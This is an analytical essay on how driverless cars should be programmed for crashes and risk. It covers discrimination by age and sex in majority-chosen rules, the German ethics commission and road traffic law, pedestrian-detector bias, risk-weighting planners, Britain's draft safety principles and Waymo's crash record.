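Liu takes an example from Patrick Lin in which a car must hit either an elderly woman or a child. Liu thinks a single driver who hit the woman could defend the choice with reasons many people would accept. But a system that did the same every time would discriminate by age and sex, which he considers illegal and undesirable.

It is a little puzzling how an act that is defensible once could become indefensible when repeated. If a driver hits the woman because she is old, he has already discriminated against her by age. Part of the difference is that we readily excuse somebody who had no time to think. The rest is that a policy, unlike one driver's reaction, puts people outside the crash at a standing disadvantage. Every elderly woman in the city would know that the cars are programmed to favor younger people over her, and that the authorities approved this.

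The extra risk might still be tiny, because these conflicts are rare. This matters for road safety, but much less for whether the rule discriminates. A law that gave one ethnic group priority for lifeboats would be objectionable even if ships almost never sank.

Liu also worries that anti-discrimination law would miss such patterns. A manufacturer could defend each crash by arguing that the software was reducing harm overall, and call the pattern a side effect. American courts have often required proof of intent. In Memphis v. Greene (1981), the city had closed a street through a white neighbourhood, which mainly inconvenienced black drivers. The Supreme Court held that this unequal effect did not prove an intention to discriminate. Software has no intentions, which could make a claim even harder to prove.

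This concern seems right about side effects, but it is less worrying for rules that come from a vote. If engineers program a car to favour women because a survey supported it, that is direct discrimination, and it is easier to prove than most because their intention is on record.

### Which features could justify a difference?

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the feature. It is clearly true of race and gender but more doubtful for crossing on red, which people can choose not to do. Saving the larger group disadvantages people when they are alone, but most of us are sometimes alone and sometimes in company, so this rule, unlike one based on gender, does not consistently disadvantage the same people.

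A preference for sparing people of high social status might look useful, since society loses a great deal when a brilliant surgeon dies. Liu extends this reasoning by imagining an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes driverless cars avoid whoever carries it. At first only a few people get one, such as Nobel laureates. Then others demand or buy them. If everybody had one, the devices would be useless, so the makers would have to introduce ranks. A car about to crash would then compare the devices around it and spare the person with the highest rank, or save time by looking only for the person with the lowest.

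Rich people already buy protection, but the immunity device redirects danger onto a passer-by, which a bodyguard doesn't normally do. A car programmed with the preference for executives found in the Moral Machine experiment would do the same without a transmitter, if its cameras could recognise an executive.

### The outvoted and the missing

Some groups have little influence on survey results because few of their members take part. Most of the Moral Machine's visitors lived in Europe or the United States, according to Prospect. Even with careful sampling, Bigman and Gray recruited only 328 of the 467 Americans over 58 they wanted for their first study. They surveyed no one under 18, although one of the questions was about children's lives. They also point out that the Moral Machine did not test religion or disability, so visitors could not choose to spare disabled people as a group.

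Better sampling can fix some of this, but it can't stop a group from being outvoted. Suppose wheelchair users have the most at stake in a rule and make up 1 per cent of a perfectly representative sample. Even if every one of them opposes the rule, they reduce its support by at most one percentage point.

Liu suggests asking pedestrians and others at risk as well as passengers. He compares this to asking the workmen tied to the tracks what the bystander should do. Asking the workmen is a good way to learn about harms that a bystander would overlook. But the five would presumably vote to turn the trolley and the one would vote against, so we still need a reason for or against letting the majority decide.

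### Helmets and seat belts

A rule can also burden a group that nobody dislikes. In another of Lin's examples, which Liu discusses, a driverless car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The motorcyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will hit her. *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (Furey and Hill, 2020) adapts the example to seat belts. A car that can't stop will crash into a vehicle whose passenger is not wearing a seat belt, unless it diverts into another vehicle whose passenger is wearing one. It would have to divert to save the most lives, but this seems immoral to Furey and Hill. They think it matters whether a rule encourages recklessness.

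The worry about recklessness is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that a rider whom a car hits has a 30 per cent chance of dying with a helmet and a 50 per cent chance without one. She can expect N ordinary crashes in which the car has no choice, and c crashes in which it must choose between her and a rider who has made the opposite decision about helmets. With a helmet, the car always hits her. Without one, it hits her only in the ordinary crashes. Wearing the helmet is safer as long as

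$$0.3\,(N + c) < 0.5\,N, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c < \tfrac{2}{3}N$$

The car would have to face such choices two-thirds as often as it has ordinary crashes before it made sense for a rider to go without a helmet. Nobody expects them to be nearly that common, although some riders might misjudge the odds.

The complaint about fairness is stronger. The rider bought a helmet to protect herself, and the rule makes it a reason to hit her. Defenders of the rule can answer that it saves lives. On these figures, 0.3 riders die per choice, compared with 0.4 if the car ignores helmets and chooses at random. Whether ignoring helmets is worth one extra death in ten such crashes is a moral question. "Save more lives", the most popular preference in the surveys, does not settle it, because people who endorse that preference are probably thinking of five pedestrians against one and not of helmets.

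Anti-discrimination law doesn't normally protect helmet wearers, but the same reasoning applies to groups it does protect, because people's bodies also affect their chances of survival. A rule can therefore shift risk between age groups without mentioning age. Old people are frailer, so a car that compared chances of survival would tend to hit younger adults instead. A car that aimed to protect its passengers might hit whatever is lightest, and Liu cites Lin's observation that this would put children at greater risk.

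### What if the majority wants impartiality?

Defenders of majority rule have a good reply. Bigman and Gray found that when surveys let people say that a car should ignore gender, fitness or status, large majorities say so. Following the majority on these features would therefore mean not discriminating. The argument's first premise describes what people choose when they have only two options, but a sensible government would ask them about rules instead.

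The reply shows that majority rule need not lead to discrimination, and that critics shouldn't treat the Moral Machine's totals as the will of the people. But it makes protection from discrimination depend on the result of a poll. If a popular film caused support for ignoring gender to fall to 45 per cent next year, hardly anyone who opposes sexist cars today would conclude that they had become acceptable, so the poll isn't the reason people oppose them.

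Part of the case for rights is that some interests should be safe from the next vote, even though parliaments enact rights by voting. Many constitutions therefore make basic rights hard to change, and Germany's does not let parliament abolish its guarantee of human dignity, however large the majority.

### Age

Age is the hardest feature to classify. Favouring the young is popular in some surveys and unpopular in others, and there are serious arguments for it that do not apply to race or status.

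One argument for favouring the young is that a child who dies usually loses more years of life. Another is that favouring the child is fairer, because an 80-year-old has already had most of the life that the child hopes to have. A third is that everyone who lives long enough will belong to both groups, so a rule that favours the young protects each of us when we are young, whereas a rule that favours women never favours men.

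Suppose a ten-year-old has 70 years left, an old person has 10, and a car must hit one of them. You will be in one such crash during your life, but you don't know whether as a child or as an old person. If cars choose at random, you have an even chance of being killed and lose 20 years on average. If cars spare the child, you have the same chance of being killed but lose only 5 years on average, because the crash can kill you only in old age. Under these assumptions, it seems reasonable to want the second rule for yourself.

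People who are old now would not get these terms, because they grew up without the protection and would now face the added risk. Many reforms similarly burden people who missed the benefits, as when people who attended worse schools pay for better ones, but under this reform some older people would die.

If a car should spare the young because they have more years left to live, it should also spare a woman rather than a man of the same age, since women live several years longer on average. The same reasoning would count against people with serious illnesses, some disabled people, and the poor wherever they die younger. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can't defend a preference for the young on years of life alone. How bad death is for different people remains disputed. *Autonomous Vehicles, the Badness of Death, and Discrimination* (2022) examines that question together with the definition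 of direct discrimination.

A narrower rule that spared children over adults but otherwise ignored age would avoid some of these difficulties. It could be justified by adults' special duties towards children instead of by years of life saved. But it would still treat a 17-year-old very differently from an 18-year-old, and a camera could mistake a short adult for a child.

A preference for sparing the young need not express contempt for anyone, and it isn't simply ageism. But the best case for it needs two things that surveys don't provide: a rule that stays in place for a lifetime, and a reason to count years of life when choosing between people of different ages but not when choosing between men and women.

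### The German rules

Germany decided against using age. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of 14, chaired by a former constitutional judge, with members from philosophy, law, the car industry, consumer groups and the Catholic Church. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents and makes four points:

- It strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
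- It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- It forbids those who create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third points look inconsistent, because a car that swerves to injure one person instead of three seems to be offsetting victims against one another. The Ethics Commission tries to reconcile them by arguing that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. If the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, it is at that point in everyone's interest, including those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

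Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. It follows the Federal Constitutional Court, which in 2006 overturned a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The commission allows that matters may be different when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them can be saved. Its members could not agree on this and asked for further study.

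Few rules will strictly meet the condition that everyone's risk must fall equally. A rule that favours As over Bs fails it. So does a rule that compares chances of survival, because it leaves people with helmets worse off than people without. Even a rule that minimises the number of people hit does less for somebody who always travels alone. The condition is therefore more useful for excluding rules that put a group at a lasting disadvantage than as a test that a rule must pass exactly.

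The Bundestag turned part of this into law on 20 May 2021, the date given in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The provision is still in force. It stands in section 1e of the road traffic act, and the current text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), includes amendments up to 12 May 2026. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that

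- is designed to avoid and reduce damage;
- takes the importance of different legal interests into account if it can't avoid harming one of them, and gives human life the highest priority;
- does not weigh lives any further by personal characteristics if it can't avoid endangering one person or another.

The government's explanation of the bill, in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*, bases these requirements on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and of life and bodily integrity. It repeats the commission's examples of personal characteristics: age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. According to the explanation, the law doesn't deal with particular dilemmas because any list of them would be incomplete.

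The law contains no ban on offsetting victims and doesn't say whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting three, though the commission covered both. The third requirement doesn't settle the second question, because the number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic, though the constitution may. It's also unclear whether wearing a helmet counts as a personal characteristic. Section 1e is much clearer about which reasons a car must not use than about what it should do.

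The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, contain the same ban. They also prohibit the car from putting the protection of people inside it above that of people outside, which seems to rule out an egoistic setting. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to cover automated valet parking, but left both provisions unchanged.

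### Extra care for vulnerable people

The next point of the European rules is that cars should take road users' vulnerability into account when avoiding a collision or making it less severe. Children and people with walking frames are more vulnerable than most, so the rules may seem to recommend weighing people by their characteristics after forbidding it.

The two provisions mostly apply at different moments. The ban concerns the choice of which life to endanger. Care for vulnerable people usually begins earlier, when a car slows down near a school or leaves more room for a cyclist. This delays its passengers by a few seconds and doesn't normally transfer a deadly risk to anyone else. Walking and cycling are also things most people do at times, unlike being a woman or being 80, and cars create most of the danger in these encounters. The Ethics Commission likewise wants cars to drive defensively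 and to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

The case for extra care is weaker where the two do conflict. If a car must endanger either a cyclist or the driver of a heavy lorry, its choice can depend on how well the lorry protects its driver. But if it must endanger either a frail pedestrian or a strong one, a choice based on vulnerability would depend on physical constitution, a criterion the German commission prohibits.

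Participants in the York workshop preferred to improve safety for everyone rather than have cars identify protected groups. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme reports that they thought a car should predict where people are going and give all pedestrians time to finish crossing. A car that waits until the road is clear gives a slow walker the time she needs without knowing her age. But testers do need such information, because they have to check, for instance, whether the car recognises wheelchair users as pedestrians.

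### Discrimination that nobody voted for

A car can't apply any crash rule to someone it hasn't detected. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) explicitly set dilemmas aside and asked the simpler question of whether the components of research-grade pedestrian detectors work equally well for all skin tones. The components performed worse on people with darker skin.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images of real streets, in which the researchers had labelled people by gender, age and skin tone. The largest problem was age. The detectors missed children at a rate 20.14 per cent higher than adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how posture and partly hidden bodies affect detection, lists higher miss rates for children and for people with darker skin among the known biases. Disabled people may face a similar problem. Ian Moura's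 *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, a brief for an American disability rights organisation, examines bias against them in pedestrian detection and in how cars behave in collisions.

These figures come from research software that analyses camera images, but many driverless cars also use radar and laser sensors, which don't depend on skin colour. We therefore can't infer from the figures how much more often a car on the road would hit a child. But cars rely on detection on every trip and might never use a rule for choosing between victims. Even if the public voted overwhelmingly to save children, cars could still hit children more often than adults because they detected them too late.

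Nobody chose this disparity, so it fits Liu's worry about the law better than a majority's preference does. Trying to prove that somebody meant a detector to overlook children would be hopeless. A claim of indirect discrimination has a better chance, at least in countries such as Britain, where it doesn't require intent. The manufacturer would then have to justify the disparity, which would be difficult if it had never measured its detectors' performance for each group.

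Detection errors are also easier to correct fairly. A better detector can find more children without missing more adults, whereas a car that must hit someone from one of two groups can spare one person only by harming the other. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme recommends that manufacturers use representative training data and verify that their vehicles recognise every kind of person as human.

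## Setting norms through risk, traffic rules and public deliberation

Better training data would help a car detect children, but some of what its cameras record would still be ambiguous. Somebody has to decide what the car should do in ambiguous cases, and that decision affects every trip. Several proposals for setting norms start from such decisions, or from traffic law, and leave aside the rare crash in which somebody has to die.

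### Choosing what to overlook

In the street-or-dog example from Chan and colleagues, the car acts as if there were a dog even though street is likelier. We can turn the example into a general rule. Let p be the probability that something is there, and let k be how many times worse it is to overlook it than to see it when it isn't there. Overlooking it has an expected cost of kp, and reporting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the car should report it whenever

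$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

For the dog, k is 2 and the threshold is one third, so a probability of 40 per cent is enough. If k is 99 for a pedestrian, 1 per cent is enough. Standard software in effect sets k to 1 for everything, and an engineer who keeps that setting has made a moral choice, quite possibly without noticing.

A high k makes the car brake for more shadows, which the driver behind may not expect. Chan and colleagues surveyed 520 members of the public about this balance. Respondents rated mistakes on a scale from 1 to 1,000,000, imagining themselves either as passengers or outside the car. The researchers then fed the average answers into image-recognition software and counted the people it overlooked in a standard set of European street photographs. The distances are their assumed stopping distances from 50 and 30 km/h.

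| Costs used | People overlooked within 46.5 m | People overlooked within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 745 | 90 |
| Participants imagining being outside the car | 607 | 82 |
| Participants imagining being passengers | 534 | 77 |

The gain cost little. With the passengers' answers, 85.0 per cent of what the software labelled as human really was human, compared with 88.2 per cent under the standard rule. (The test covered only cameras.)

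In the last two rows, participants who imagined being outside the car rated mistaking a person for road about six times as bad as the passengers did, yet the software overlooked more people when it used the first group's answers. This happened because that group also gave the opposite mistake a high rating. Suppose one person rates missing a pedestrian at 1,000,000 and a false alarm at 100,000, while another chooses 10,000 and 100. The first person rates a missed pedestrian as worse, but her k is only 10, so the car ignores a possible pedestrian until the probability that one is there reaches about 9 per cent. The second person's k is 100, so his car reacts at about 1 per cent. Chan and colleagues suggest that future surveys should show participants how their answers would affect the car's behaviour on the road.

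### Distributing risk

Once a car has detected the people around it, it has to choose a path, and each path exposes them to different risks. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that takes this into account on every trip. Many times during a drive, the software does the following:

1. It generates a large number of possible paths, predicts where everyone else will go, and estimates each road user's risk on each path.
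2. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no other.
3. It scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress. If no acceptable path is left, it scores them on risk alone.
4. It takes the path with the lowest score and starts again.

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate the harm from American crash records, mainly using how abruptly the impact would change the person's speed. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h changes her speed by 28.6 km/h and its own by 1.4 km/h, so nearly all the harm falls on her. The model leaves out age, gender and property damage.

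The total risk score combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- J_B, the overall risk, is the average risk of everyone involved.
- J_E, equality, is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M, priority for the worst-off, depends on the greatest harm anybody could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- J_R, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk of people who brought it about, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, though never zero weight.

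The limit on acceptable risk is the fifth principle. Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose.

Suppose a driverless car is overtaking a cyclist while another car comes the other way. It can pass close to the cyclist or pull out further, towards the oncoming car. Here are some invented risks, in thousandths:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | J_B | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
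| Pass close | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Pull out | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Passing close to the cyclist creates less overall risk than pulling out, but pulling out distributes the risk more equally. If only these two principles count, the car pulls out whenever equality has more than half the weight of overall risk. Staying behind the cyclist is probably safer than either, and the limit on acceptable risk is meant to make the car do that.

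The equality principle can also recommend a choice that few people have in mind when they say that risk should be fairly distributed. A car might have to choose between a path with a risk of 6 for the cyclist alone and a path with a risk of 5 for each of the three people. With equal weights, the first path scores 2 + 4 = 6 and the second scores 5 + 0 = 5. Unless the worst-off principle changes the result, the car takes the second path. This lowers the cyclist's risk by 1 but exposes two other people to a risk of 5 each.

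Responsibility is also difficult to assign. The girl in Santa Monica ran into the road between two cars. If the planner classed that as breaking a rule, it would give less weight to her safety. Most of us don't hold a nine-year-old responsible the way we would an adult, but a planner that ignores age can't make that distinction. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that responsibility can be arbitrarily complicated, and mention a pedestrian who runs into the road because somebody is chasing him.

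The researchers ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with equal weights, and compared it with a "selfish" planner that considers only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner's car faced about as much risk as the selfish one, while pedestrians and cyclists faced considerably less. The simulated crashes support this less clearly, since there were few of them and the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the researchers could not test the responsibility principle.

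Work on such planners has continued, mostly off public roads. Geisslinger (2021) had already put three of the principles into equations, and TUM (2023), the Munich university where the planner originated, announced that it would test the code in traffic with its research vehicle EDGAR. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics (2026)* notes that planners usually calculate risk from the car's own point of view, and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of everyone on the road.

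Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify the weights. They want society to agree on them, but they also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently, which would bring back the problems of personal and regional settings.

### Care on the road

Another starting point is to hold the car to the duty of care that traffic law places on drivers. Drivers must take reasonable care not to injure people whom their driving could foreseeably harm. English courts judge that care by the standard of a competent driver. In 1971 the Court of Appeal held even a learner to that standard, although she had been doing her best. By the same reasoning, a company could not excuse its car on the grounds that the software was new.

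In the tunnel problem, this approach focuses on the car's speed. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should go slowly enough to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. A car that approaches a narrow tunnel on a mountain road at that speed can usually stop for a child who is already in the road. If a child runs out too late for the car to stop, the car should still brake, but it is not at fault for being there.

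The approach also implies that whoever failed to maintain the runaway lorry's brakes has wronged the people on the crossing. But the driverless car still owes care to the man in the small car, so it may not push him into the lorry's path. This conclusion matches the usual verdict on Footbridge but doesn't use that verdict as a premise.

The duty of care doesn't settle what a car should do when it owes the same care to two people and can protect only one. If its brakes fail and it must hit either a man or a woman, both crossing legally, traffic law doesn't determine which. Traffic rules can also conflict with the duty of care. For example, a car that won't cross a solid white line to avoid a fallen cyclist defeats the purpose of the law by following it literally.

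### Dilemmas as a kind of risk

The European Commission's independent expert group on driverless cars published 20 recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. Chan and colleagues write that the group expects acceptable behaviour in dilemmas to "organically emerge" from principles for distributing risk. The group's fifth recommendation allows cars to behave differently around vulnerable road users, to make up for the unequal risks they face in traffic today.

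We can test the idea of a limiting case on the Munich planner by raising the risks to certainty. Suppose a car with failed brakes must hit either five people ahead or one at the side, and anyone it hits would suffer the greatest possible harm. Leaving out the passenger, the average risk is 5/6 if the car goes straight on and 1/6 if it swerves. The average difference in risk between two people is 1/3 either way, and the worst harm is also the same. The car therefore swerves, as most people think the driver in Trolley Driver should.

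With the runaway lorry, the same planner would leave the small car alone, mainly because it calculates only the risk of collisions with the driverless car itself, and not because of its principles. The lorry endangers the people on the crossing, so their deaths don't enter the score, but the death of the man in the small car would. In effect, the planner distinguishes between killing and letting die because of which collisions its designers chose to count, even though no weight in the formula represents that distinction. A planner's behaviour in dilemmas does emerge from how it distributes risk, but that behaviour can depend on technical decisions that nobody has discussed as moral ones.

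### The British draft

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft of ten principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, cars should, among other things, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, take particular care around people at risk, and respond to the emergency services.

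The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive tired, distracted or drunk. It decided against asking for more, partly because nobody had defined what a better-than-careful driver would do. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because British fleets are too small to provide the data. A rough calculation supports this last reason. About five people die for every billion miles that vehicles travel in Britain, so even a fleet that killed nobody would need to drive some 600 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower.

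None of the ten principles specifies whom a car should hit. The sixth, which comes closest, is that cars should minimise risk to everybody and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Suppose driverless cars saved 300 people in cars each year but killed 20 more cyclists than human drivers did. The department's explanation implies that this would be unacceptable, because overall safety should not be improved by making any group less safe. But the principle itself forbids only a disproportionate increase, and somebody could argue that 20 deaths are proportionate to 300 lives saved. The draft relies on the word "disproportionate" to settle this conflict between overall risk and equality, which the Munich planner settles with weights.

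The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline given in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

### Asking people to think it over

The British government's several public consultations show how deliberation differs from a poll. When an earlier government asked whether driverless cars should match competent and careful drivers, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that cars could reach the proposed one. These complaints would require opposite responses from a government, but the percentages don't distinguish them.

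The department also commissioned six workshops in three places, where participants discussed the "careful and competent" standard. They gave it moderate support, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. Many found the phrase ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark. In a poll, someone who took the phrase to mean "average" would simply have counted as an opponent.

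Deliberation gives people information, time, and other people's reasons before they answer. Chan and colleagues' survey about image recognition shows why this can matter. The 412 participants who rated its difficulty gave it an average of 3 out of 5, "challenging", and one wrote that you don't understand some of the questions until you have answered them several times. Yet the researchers averaged people's first answers together with their last. A workshop could have shown participants how many pedestrians the car would overlook with the settings they chose, and how often it would brake unnecessarily, and then let them revise those settings.

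Workshops also have weaknesses. Few people attend, confident speakers can dominate, and the organisers choose the questions. In this case they asked how safe the cars should be, which leaves open how cars should divide the remaining risk between, say, cyclists and passengers. Deliberation may also fail to produce agreement, and then somebody still has to decide. But unlike a bare percentage, it gives policymakers reasons they can respond to, which a method like collective reflective equilibrium needs.

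### What fleets have been judged on

Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent, those that injured cyclists 86 per cent, and those that injured motorcyclists 82 per cent. So the overall gain in safety doesn't seem to have come at the expense of any of these groups, although the figures are not broken down by age or disability.

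These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

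Waymo's figures improved least for rear-end collisions. Injury crashes of this type fell by 48 per cent, and they make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't show which vehicle ran into which, or why, but how readily a car brakes for a doubtful shape also affects the people behind it, like the motorcyclist in Tempe.

In November 2026 California nonetheless banned Waymo from its freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures. The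 state's motor vehicle department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo suspended freeway rides across the country.

The ban is compatible with the good crash figures, partly because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The figures also compare its cars with average drivers, whereas the regulator was in effect applying the standard of a careful driver. Entering a construction zone where people may be working falls short of that standard even if nobody gets hurt. The British draft would also treat both kinds of incident as failures, since it requires cars to obey temporary restrictions and respond to the emergency services.

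Neither the crash figures nor the freeway order concerns a choice between victims. The Phoenix crash comes closest of those described earlier, but there is no sign that the software was choosing whom to hit. Crash statistics are a poor way to find such a choice because they record what a car hit but not the other paths its planner rejected.

### Whether the weights bring the intuitions back

A critic can object that all these methods still rest on moral judgments. Somebody has to decide that failing to detect a dog is twice as bad as a false alarm, how much equality should weigh against overall risk, and when an increase in risk is disproportionate. If these judgments come from intuition, it isn't obvious what we have gained by giving up trolley cases.

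Defenders can reply that these are general judgments of the kind Königs recommends. Overlooking a person is worse than braking for a shadow, and nobody should bear a much larger risk than others without a good reason. People can assess these claims without imagining a particular victim, and can challenge them in public. People who choose between two pictured crashes, by contrast, often give no reason that others could examine.

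This reply works better for the direction of a judgment than for its size. Nearly everybody agrees that k should be greater than 1 for pedestrians, but that doesn't settle whether it should be 10 or 1,000. To choose a number, people will probably think of examples, such as how often they would tolerate a car braking for nothing. Geisslinger and colleagues plan to survey users about which weights they prefer, but this survey would have the usual problems. Even the legal idea of reasonable care has developed largely through judges' decisions in individual cases.

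So intuitions about cases still play a role, but the cases are more familiar. Most people have waited behind a cyclist or braked too late, while few have chosen between two deaths. Judges also hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. Such judgments can still be wrong, but they are subject to checks that a five-second answer to a picture lacks.

We also often don't need an exact weight for equality. In the overtaking example, the car pulls out for any weight on equality above half the weight on overall risk. A committee whose members favour weights of 1, 2 and 3 times that of overall risk can therefore agree on what the car should do. They need to argue only about situations where their weights lead to different choices, and engineers can search for those in simulation.

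Openness is harder to guarantee because, although the Munich researchers published their code, a commercial car that relies on neural networks may contain no list of weights for anybody to inspect. Its behaviour still implies trade-offs. If a software update saves ten seconds per trip but raises the chance that somebody dies by one in ten million, then over ten million trips it saves about three years of travelling time and causes one death on average. People can debate whether that trade-off is acceptable even if no engineer ever considered it.

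To work out such trade-offs, regulators need to know how far each fleet drives as well as how often it crashes. According to IIHS, American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.
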